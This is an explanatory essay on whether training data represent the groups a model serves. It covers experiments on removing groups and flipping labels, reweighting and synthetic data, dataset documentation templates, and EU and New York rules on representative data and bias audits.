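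Some communities don't want outside companies to collect their language. Moorkens and Jannet describe Māori groups in New Zealand who regard language data as a *taonga*, a treasure the community owns collectively. These groups want Māori to control how people create, collect, use and store the data, so that technology companies can't exploit it. A company that added Māori text to a dataset without their agreement would improve its coverage of the language, but it would be doing what these groups object to.

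The usual way to opt out of web crawling doesn't give a community this control, because the choice belongs to each website's owner. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, a file in which the owner can tell crawlers to stay away. A broadcaster can leave its Māori pages open to crawlers even if most Māori speakers would rather keep them out of training data. Nor can speakers who want their language in the data open a site to crawlers if its owner has blocked them.

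## Does adding or reweighting data make models fairer?

Adding records from a missing group sometimes makes a model work better for that group, as when researchers retrained a gender classifier on FairFace. But other researchers have removed whole groups from training data and seen hardly any effect.

### Removing a group from the training data

In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues argue that researchers overrate the effect of missing records on fairness. They used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In each, they removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In separate runs, they kept all the group's records but changed the same percentages of its positive labels to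 negative. They ran each version ten times.

The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points. For the tabular datasets, a positive is the desirable outcome, such as a good credit rating, and for the medical images it is the presence of disease, because a missed diagnosis can leave a patient untreated.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Untouched data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
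|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income), women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult (high income), unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Compas (no reoffending), African Americans | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime (low violent crime), non-white communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German (good credit), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
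| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin tumours), darker skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases, women in the Adult dataset and women in the chest X-rays. On the German credit data, the results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 13 points on unmodified data) that the experiment could have missed a sizeable change.

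Removing 80% of a group can still leave plenty of records. The Adult training data that Rolf and colleagues used contain 10,771 women, so more than 2,000 remain after such a cut. The gap for women hardly changed until no women were left, and then it jumped. This is probably because Adult records whether a person is a "husband" or a "wife", and a model trained only on men can't learn what being a wife indicates about income.

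Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap in true positive rates. The model trained only on married people identified 37% of unmarried high earners, up from 29%, probably because it predicted high incomes more often: 45% of married people had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people. It probably also mistook more low earners for high earners, which the true positive rate doesn't measure.

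### Wrong labels did more damage

Flipping labels had a much larger effect than removing records. When the researchers flipped all the positive labels for women in the chest X-rays, the model's true positive rate for women fell from 44% to 3%, while the rate for men stayed at around 50%. No real dataset is likely to be that bad, but flipping only 20% of the labels widened the gap between men and women more than removing all the women's records did.

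Compas, a dataset of American defendants, looks like an exception because the rates for both groups fell by similar amounts, leaving the gap almost unchanged. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, flipping every positive label for African Americans reduced the share the model correctly cleared from 68% to 7% for African Americans and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. With another type of model, both rates fell to zero, so judging by the gap alone would make that model look perfectly fair.

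The datasets differ in how easily a model can work out which group a person belongs to. The researchers trained a separate classifier to guess group membership from the other features, and its AUC was 0.998 for sex in the chest X-rays and 0.69 for race in Compas. A model that can tell the groups apart can learn the wrong labels for one group and the right labels for the other, but if it can't, the wrong labels affect both groups. When the researchers removed the features most closely linked to sex from the Adult data, flipping labels widened the gap less.

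Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe a similar experiment on medical images. They mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as healthy in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Where a classifier identified the group with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above that, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify. When the groups are hard to tell apart and wrong labels are a small share of the total, the mislabelled group can benefit from the other group's correct labels. In Compas, the share of wrong labels was not small, and both groups did worse.

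Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out. Omission gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, by 1 to 13 points, but the standard deviations of these differences ranged from 6 to 17 points. Dividing them by √10, for the ten runs, gives a rough standard error. By that measure, omission clearly helped only for unmarried people, where the difference was about seven standard errors. Omission had narrowed their gap by 7 points even when the labels were correct. For the chest X-rays, including women was better by about three standard errors. The other six differences were about two standard errors or less.

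The experiment therefore shows that omission can produce a smaller gap, but not that it usually does. A smaller gap also doesn't mean the group is better off. The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend using scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing first, since a test on mislabelled data would miss the problem.

### Women and men in chest X-rays

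An earlier study of the same chest X-rays, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020), reached a more worrying conclusion about missing records. The researchers trained models on sets of 48,568 images, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. They included the same number of cases of each disease for men and women, so differences in how common a disease was could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and checked it on a second collection, CheXpert, and with two other network designs.

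Models did worse on whichever sex was missing from the training data. Even with a 25/75 split, the average AUC across the 14 diseases was significantly lower for the minority sex than with a balanced training set. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men did about as well for each sex as a model trained only on that sex.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Ceccon and colleagues also found a wider gap on these X-rays when they removed all the women. The studies also used different measures, the true positive rate and AUC, and only the first depends on a model's cut-off. Larrazabal and colleagues replaced the missing women with men, whereas Ceccon and colleagues deleted them without replacement. The effect called "significant" in one paper may therefore be much the same as the one called "minor" in the other.

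Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the X-ray experiment with one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had up to 184. The share of women in the training data still affected the results for some diseases, but it did not fully explain the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models trained and tested on NIH images did better on men even when every training image showed a woman, whereas on CheXpert the models did better on women.

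The gap between the sexes changes direction between hospitals, so anatomy is unlikely to explain it. Cropping the breasts out of the images did not close it. When Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model had trained on. They found signs of widespread label errors, especially in NIH. Software had extracted the labels from doctors' reports, and such software can record "no change from previous" as no disease. If such errors are more common for one sex in the test images, changing the training data will not close the measured gap.

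### When a group's own records matter

The error model of Rolf and colleagues helps to reconcile these results. In it, only part of a group's error depends on the group's own number of records (n_g). That part is proportional to n_g^(−p), so having ten times as many records multiplies it by 10^(−p). They fitted the error model to five datasets by training models on many different mixes of two groups.

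| Group | Task | Fitted p | Change in that part with ten times the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photographs | Does it move by air or land? | 0.47 | −66% |
| Patients aged 55 or over | Is a skin lesion malignant? | 0.20 | −37% |
| Reviews of history books | What rating did the reader give? | 0.074 | −16% |
| Women in Adult | Is income over $50,000? | 0.018 | −4% |

In the photographs, the other group is cars and planes. Learning that planes fly and cars don't does little to help a model classify birds and horses, so it needs examples of animals too. In Adult, education and working hours probably predict income in a fairly similar way for women and men. By the fitted formula, removing 80% of the women from Adult would raise the part of the error that depends on their own records by only 3%, which fits the flat result that Ceccon and colleagues found. The formula does not cover a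 group with no records at all, and Rolf and colleagues applied it to Adult only above 50 records per group. They also warn against relying on the formula's exact values, because quite different values can fit the same results.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict, before collecting more data, whether a group's share of the training data will matter. They found that a better predictor than two common guesses was how differently an already trained model represents the two groups internally, among cases with the same label. The guesses, that the scarcest group or the worst-served group would gain most, did not reliably predict the results.

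In one test, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to classify them as odd or even. Training only on red digits hardly affected accuracy on green ones, because colour is irrelevant to the task, but training only on digits below five made the model much worse on the higher ones.

Alloula and colleagues then adapted two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images, to a new task. Balancing the new training images by sex or race had little effect, but balancing them by X-ray angle or imaging procedure raised average accuracy within those groups by 2 or 3 percentage points. A model may detect fluid around the lungs in the same way for everyone, even if it can identify a patient's sex from the X-ray, but the same fluid looks different from the side.

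These effects are modest, and the researchers only compared pairs of broad groups. Even if the balance between white and non-white patients doesn't matter, for example, a shortage of patients from one ethnic group could still matter. The researchers also worry that people could use the result as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups.

More records from a group therefore help most when the group's pattern differs from the majority's and its labels are sound.

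### Collecting more records

If a group does need more records, developers have to decide how many. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could guide that choice. They used 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books to fit their formula, then calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for whichever genre the model handled worse. New training sets with that mix did better on the worse-served genre than sets with equal numbers of each genre or with the population's proportions, and the overall error did not rise.

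The recommended mix, though, depended on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. For a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from almost zero to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from almost zero to 82%. A pilot can suggest which group needs more records, but it is a poor guide to exactly how many, especially if the final dataset will be much larger.

Extra data can also make a model worse. In one collection of skin images, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Training without that study raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

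### Weights and repeated records

Weighting is cheaper because it uses the records a developer already has. As in survey weighting, each record counts in proportion to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the dataset:

w = P / P̂

The learning algorithm then minimises the weighted average of its errors instead of the plain average. In the earlier example, group B makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the dataset, so the weights were about 0.84 for A and 4 for B. In a dataset of 10,000 records, A has 9,500 and B has 500.

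By Kish's formula, the effective sample size with these weights is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / (9,500 × 0.84² + 500 × 4²) ≈ 6,800

If errors vary equally in both groups, the weighted dataset estimates the population's error about as precisely as 6,800 records in the right proportions would. Weighting gives the 500 people in B more influence on the algorithm, but it adds no new information about the group.

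The effective sample size falls quickly as the reweighted group gets smaller. If B had ten records, each would need a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would fall to about 250. Errors on those ten people would then carry a fifth of the weight in the average error that training minimizes. If B had no records, there would be nothing to weight, as happened in the Adult experiment after Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women.

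In oversampling, the developer repeats each record from B, or draws from B more often during training, until the group has the desired share. Four copies of a record have about the same influence as one record with a weight of four, and they contain no more information.

In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting had little effect on the Adult dataset and on a dataset of online students, and it increased errors on book reviews. Drawing more often from the smaller group helped somewhat on the image tasks, mainly when that group made up a very small share of the training data. Starting with a better mix of records helped more. Weights can fail when a very flexible model already fits every training example, because there are no training errors left for the weights to emphasize.

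### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also set the algorithm to reduce error for whichever group has the highest error. Rolf and colleagues call this group distributionally robust optimization. The algorithm calculates each group's average error and chooses the model whose highest group average is lowest, however few records that group has.

Suppose the algorithm can choose between two models.

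| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error for A | 5% | 8% |
| Error for B | 25% | 15% |
| Average in the dataset (95/5) | 6% | 8.35% |
| Average with weights (80/20) | 9% | 9.4% |
| Worst group | 25% | 15% |

Ordinary training and weighted training would both select Model 1. Worst-group training would select Model 2, which raises the population's error rate by 0.4 points but lowers B's by ten points. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people.

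This trade-off doesn't always occur in real models. On two image tasks, Rolf and colleagues found that worst-group training reduced group errors more than weighted sampling did, and in some cases it also reduced the overall error. As with weighting, the benefit was largest when one group was very scarce and shrank as the mix of training data improved.

Worst-group training is risky when a group's error is high because its labels are wrong. If assessors have wrongly labeled a fifth of the qualified people in B as unqualified, even a model that classified everyone correctly would appear to make many errors on B. The algorithm would keep giving B more weight, which would push the model further toward reproducing the assessors' mistakes. The method also doesn't prevent A's error from rising, as long as it stays below B's.

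### Synthetic records

Synthetic records are ones that a program generates to resemble real data. Generating them costs much less than finding new people. Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023), in *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*, hoped that synthetic data could fill gaps in data about the global South. But they warned that a narrow source dataset produces narrow synthetic data, and recommended using real data where possible.

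*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes SMOTE, a simple method that creates a new record between two similar real ones. Given two patients aged 60 and 70 with blood pressures of 140 and 160, SMOTE might create one aged 65 with a blood pressure of 150. Filling in the space between known patients can help a model learn a smoother boundary between classes, but it can't show what a disease looks like in a kind of patient nobody has recorded.

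Newer generators learn the patterns of a whole dataset, but they can lose rare groups. Ericka Johnson and Saghi Hajisharif imitated 1990 US census data with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates records and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The original data included people from 40 countries, but one synthetic version included people from only 31, as Johnson recounts in PsyPost's *Intersectional hallucinations*. The second network mainly penalises unrealistic records, so the first can succeed without generating anyone from a country that is rare in the data.

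The missing countries were those with very few people in the original data, according to AIthropology Lab's *Sweden · When the infrequent disappears from the model* (2026). Combinations of features also changed. The original data had one woman recorded as a "husband", perhaps by mistake, while a synthetic version had 259. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson's *The ontological politics of synthetic data* (2025) argues that synthetic data tend to present the majority as normal and minimise minorities.

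A developer can easily miss such losses. If a country supplies 20 of 30,000 records, dropping them changes the dataset by less than 0.1%, so an overall quality score will barely change. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that this can hide failures on minorities. The review adds that generators are more likely to copy real people too closely when a group has few records, which makes members of small groups more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

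Developers can prevent some of the losses. Johnson and Hajisharif brought the missing countries back, but only by curating the data carefully. The generator CTGAN is designed to sample rare categories during training so that it learns to produce them. A 2020 method from Choi and colleagues uses a small unbiased sample to reweight a large biased one while the generator is learning. It doesn't need group labels, but someone still has to collect the unbiased sample.

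Generators can also change a dataset's proportions on purpose. *FairTabGen* (2025) used hospital records in which most patients were white. In the synthetic version, the share of white patients fell by about 30 percentage points and the share of Black patients rose by about the same amount, making the two groups roughly equal. The shares of women and men changed by less than one point. But the extra Black patients are still based on the smaller number of real ones. If hospitals had underdiagnosed a disease in those patients, a faithful generator would reproduce the underdiagnosis in the new records.

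Synthetic records also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Suppose a generator adds 1,500 synthetic records to the 500 real ones from group B. An analyst who treats all 2,000 as real people will calculate margins of error about half as wide as those for 500. Even if the generator reproduced the average of the 500 perfectly, the analyst's 95% confidence interval would contain the true average only about 63% of the time.

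*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) points out that training on "fair" synthetic data doesn't guarantee a fair model, and it uses synthetic data for testing instead. A large synthetic test set can cover combinations of characteristics that are too rare in a small real one. But if the generator learned from 500 members of B, none of them over 80, its data provides no evidence of how the model will treat B's oldest members, and a developer still has to find some of them to test that.

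## Documents and laws that require representative data

Many developers train models on data that other people collected. They can't tell who is missing unless the collectors recorded whom they meant to include and whom they failed to reach. Researchers have designed several templates for recording this information. A European Union law will require representative data for some AI systems starting in December 2027.

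### What the templates cover

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the sheets supplied with electronic components, which list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Dataset makers would state whether the data are a sample of a larger set, whether the sample represents that set, and how they checked. For data about people, they would also state whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by gender or race (*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, 2025).

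Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text and speech in the same year. In a data statement, a dataset's makers describe the variety of language, since "English" could mean many things. They also give the age, gender, ethnicity and first language of the speakers and of the people who labelled the data. For a web collection such as C4, most of these answers would be "unknown", but a developer who needs a model to understand African American English would at least learn that the dataset may not represent it well.

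STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024 after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. Some are for the makers of a dataset, who should describe which groups it includes, which are missing and why. The rest are for developers using the data, who should identify groups a model might serve badly in the place where doctors will use it, and then test it on those groups.

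Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard wrote extra questions for datasheets. In answering them, a dataset's makers name the target population and the intended use, then describe the kind of representative sample they tried to draw, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the sampling. They also judge whether the data are good enough for that use, with measurements where possible. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard advise against claiming that a dataset is representative in general, because a sample that suits one purpose may not suit another.

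### A sample entry

The dataset in this entry is invented. It consists of photographs of the retina, which doctors use to find eye damage caused by diabetes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All 60,000 adults with diabetes in the region |
| Sampling frame | The 41,000 registered at a clinic with a retinal camera |
| People in the dataset | 18,200 who attended screening between 2021 and 2024 |
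| Type of sample | Every available record, so neither a proportional sample nor one designed for coverage |
| Known gaps | People over 80 are 9% of the dataset and 16% of the regional diabetes register (representation ratio 0.56). Two island districts have no camera and no records. Staff could not photograph some wheelchair users. Ethnicity is missing for 38% of people. |
| Uses to avoid | Estimating how common eye damage is, because people who skip screening may have more of it. Reading photographs taken with phones. Comparing accuracy between ethnic groups. |

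The field for uses to avoid follows the template in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020), which has a space for what the data should not be used for and why. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) also lists non-recommended uses among the facts that documentation should contain.

The clinics' own files could supply most of this entry, but the representation ratio requires the regional register. The files also don't show how many wheelchair users are missing, because staff have no image to file when they fail to take a photograph.

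### The Data Bias Profile

Most templates for documenting datasets require written descriptions. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues propose adding a Data Bias Profile, three numbers that a developer can calculate from the dataset alone.

The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the Adult income data, 68% of the people are men, so the difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Whether that is too high depends on whether the data should describe all adults or only people in certain kinds of work. A proportional sample of a population split 80/20 has a difference of 0.60, higher than Adult's, even though neither group is under-represented. Like the representation ratio, the representation difference doesn't measure coverage.

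The second number, the separation difference, is meant to reveal label bias. The developer trains a classifier and uses AUC to measure how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. Suppose the AUC is 0.88 within the advantaged group and 0.80 within the disadvantaged group, a difference of 0.08. Suppose also that a positive case from the advantaged group outranks a negative case from the disadvantaged group 95% of the time, while a positive case from the disadvantaged group outranks a negative case from the advantaged group 75% of the time, a difference of 0.20. The separation difference is the average of these two differences, 0.14.

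If biased assessors had followed a consistent rule that the classifier could learn perfectly, the classifier would rank every recorded positive above every recorded negative. All four figures would be 1 and the separation difference would be zero, however unfair the labels were. A real difference in outcomes between groups can also raise the separation difference when every label is correct. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the profile may not distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

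The third number is the AUC of a classifier that predicts group membership from the other features. A high AUC means the data contain strong proxies, features that indirectly reveal a protected attribute. The AUC describes only the people in the dataset. If all the women in a medical dataset came from one clinic, the clinic's name would reveal their sex in the dataset but not in the wider population.

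When the researchers deliberately added bias to datasets, each number generally changed with the kind of bias it measures and stayed fairly steady for the others. The exception was Compas, where flipping labels barely raised the separation difference. The profile has no thresholds for acceptable bias, so for now it is mainly useful for comparing datasets. The last two numbers can't be calculated for a group with no records, and all three require data on who belongs to which group.

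### Do developers fill in the forms and use them?

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) studied 7,433 dataset pages on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing machine-learning data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section of their page filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. But only 2.1% of the text on the popular datasets' pages was in the section on considerations for using the data, which covers bias and limitations. Dataset creators wrote far more about the datasets' contents and file organisation.

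A completed form can also contain unsupported claims that a dataset is representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found such claims in about 9% of the papers they surveyed from the NeurIPS dataset track. They quote a datasheet for a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, whose makers wrote that "it's representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". The forms still seem to influence what researchers write. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suspect that claims of coverage are so common partly because the datasheet's question about representativeness mentions geographic coverage.

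The best evidence on how datasheets affect behaviour comes from a small experiment by Karen Boyd (2021). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked on it. The 11 who also had a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. That is a reason to write datasheets, but engineers who notice a problem in a study may not delay a product to fix it. Boyd also did not measure whether datasheets led to models that worked better for the people at risk.

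### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service. Its rules on data apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these have sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. A weather forecasting model or an image generator is not high-risk merely because its training data have gaps.

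Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (annotated at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires training and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and accurate as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used and, as far as the purpose requires, reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A provider selling a skin cancer tool in Portugal would therefore need to consider whether images from Vienna and Queensland suited Portuguese patients. A combination of datasets can meet the standard even if none of them does alone.

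Providers must also examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a system may direct police patrols and then receive the crime records those patrols produce. Providers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

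The article sets no minimum number of records or representation ratio. "Sufficiently representative" could mean a proportional sample, coverage, or something between the two. The reference to groups fits coverage better, because a group's statistical properties are hard to establish from a handful of people, but the wording does not rule out the other readings.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons.

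| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the design, not each copy, so a company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies of it without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a biased tool in a private company could stay in use much longer.

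The missing standards matter because they are supposed to turn vague phrases into tests. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, the draft standard prEN 18284 defines metrics and methods for assessing whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. A companion page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes prEN 18283, which covers bias in data and in the design of algorithms. This includes bias that is unwanted according to the system specification set by the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system), so companies have some say in what counts as a problem.

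In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, set out to speed up the work and have key standards available by the end of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. DIN lists the draft on bias with a date of November 2026, so a finished standard by the end of that year is unlikely. A 2026 list of major AI standards from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows a quality management standard and a technical report on data governance as published, but not the standards on datasets and bias.

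Some drafts are less delayed than others. The experts finished a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity to report errors by ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of such information. Its special categories of data include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health, genetic data and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so checking for errors by sex or age faces fewer legal obstacles. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes the result as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

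The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to deployers. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
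- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data were not enough.

Article 4a took effect on 27 July 2026, so providers can check for bias more than 16 months before Article 10 first requires them to. It permits but does not require these checks for systems that are not high-risk.

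Some of the conditions could hinder good measurement. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. Deleting the data protects people from later misuse but makes it harder to find out whether a bias has returned after an update. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that this use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as National Law Review reported, and the final text kept the words "strictly necessary". In his 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, James Davenport, who leads the working group on the data standard, asked how anyone could standardise that phrase and added that help would be welcome.

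### Public summaries for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

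Such a summary can show, for example, that a model learned mostly from a few large American sites, but it gives much less information about who is missing. Providers give the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They describe the languages in the data but don't have to give each one's share. A provider could list Amharic whether it trained the model on 92,000 pages of Amharic or 92 million. The template also doesn't require test results for each language, which would be more useful to an Amharic speaker choosing between models.

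### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City regulates a hiring tool's results instead of its training data. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The law does not require the same check for disability or age.

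An audit like this can find a selection gap even if the training data matched the population, but it can't show whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another.

The city's rules also let an auditor leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the category's size and selection rate. A threshold based on the number of people would make more sense. With 10,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 190, which is enough people to reveal a large gap. With 200 applicants, a group of five is above the limit and stays in, although one decision changes its selection rate by 20 percentage points.

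The New York rule is easier to test than Article 10, but employers can also avoid it more easily. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports. Employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence hiring enough to be covered, and outsiders usually can't check that decision.

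### Representative of whom?

Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, whether data are representative depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines. A company with few images of darker skin could collect more, or it could state that its diagnostic tool is only for lighter skin. The second option makes the data fit the purpose without new images. It could protect some patients with darker skin from a wrong diagnosis, but it also leaves them without any benefit the tool offers.

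The law limits this tactic somewhat. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that a tool's intended purpose includes what the provider says in sales material as well as in the instructions. A company can't easily advertise a tool for everyone and then defend its data as representative of a narrower group. But a hospital that buys the tool may still use it on patients the instructions exclude, especially if it has no alternative.

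Even a provider who accepts a broad purpose must choose which groups to compare, because no dataset can cover every combination of characteristics and the Act does not list the groups that matter. It is sensible to start with groups for whom there is some reason to expect different errors, as STANDING Together recommends for health data.

### Disability and the limits of more data

In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), the disability scholar Philippa Duell-Piening questions whether collecting more sensitive data will correct bias. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disability comes from the interaction between a person's impairment and barriers in their surroundings. A wheelchair user may have no difficulty in one office and be unable to enter another. Developers often use health records as a substitute for data on disability, but a diagnosis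 doesn't describe the barriers. Disabled people also differ so much that many subgroups will always be tiny, and a model may treat their records as outliers even when the training data include them.

The article's second objection is about privacy. People can sometimes extract personal data from trained models, and unusual records may be at greater risk. Removing names may not help much. Suppose a dataset covers 50,000 people, one in 1,000 has a certain impairment and one in 20 was born abroad. If the two are unrelated, only two or three people will have both, and a neighbour or employer could probably recognise them. So people in groups with too few records to learn from are often the easiest to identify.

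Duell-Piening also argues that demands for complete data can put pressure on people to disclose personal information. Someone may have good reasons to hide a disability from an employer or an immigration office, and may lose control over the information if an essential service requires it. Duell-Piening adds that if the data can't fix the bias, it is hard to claim that processing them is necessary. This argument applies directly to the "strictly necessary" test in Article 4a.

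The main reply is that disparities can't be shown without data on disability. If a hiring tool rejects qualified blind applicants and no one has recorded who is blind, the company can report a good average and the applicants have little evidence for a complaint. Duell-Piening acknowledges that the UN committee that monitors the Convention has mostly supported collecting disability data for this reason, but asks it to look harder at how new technology changes the risks.

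Measuring a large gap can take far less data than training a model. Suppose a tool makes errors on 5% of all applicants, and a company tests it on 20 blind volunteers and finds five errors. If the true rate for blind people were also 5%, five or more errors would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The test is too small to estimate the real rate precisely, which could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, but it is enough to show that something is wrong. This is consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' advice to use scarce records for testing first.

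The company can also correct the problem without collecting more data about blind people. It could stop using the tool, make the application form work with screen readers, or let people ask for a human decision. So the objection is strong against mass collection for training and much weaker against small tests with volunteers who know what they are agreeing to. It still applies to people with very rare impairments, for whom even 20 volunteers may be impossible to find. For them, asking users and disability organisations what goes wrong will probably reveal more than an error rate.

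### Who has to disclose

Under the AI Act, the provider is mainly responsible for proving that its data are good enough. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, but the Act exempts those who release tools or components, other than general-purpose models, free under an open licence. If that exemption covers datasets, a company that builds on a free dataset may have to reconstruct facts that its makers never wrote down. Requiring the makers to provide this information could discourage university groups from sharing data. The Act also lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

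Most of this documentation goes to regulators, not the public. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can get it through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. A rejected job applicant has no similar right to read the provider's analysis of gaps in its data, and would have to persuade one of those bodies to examine it.
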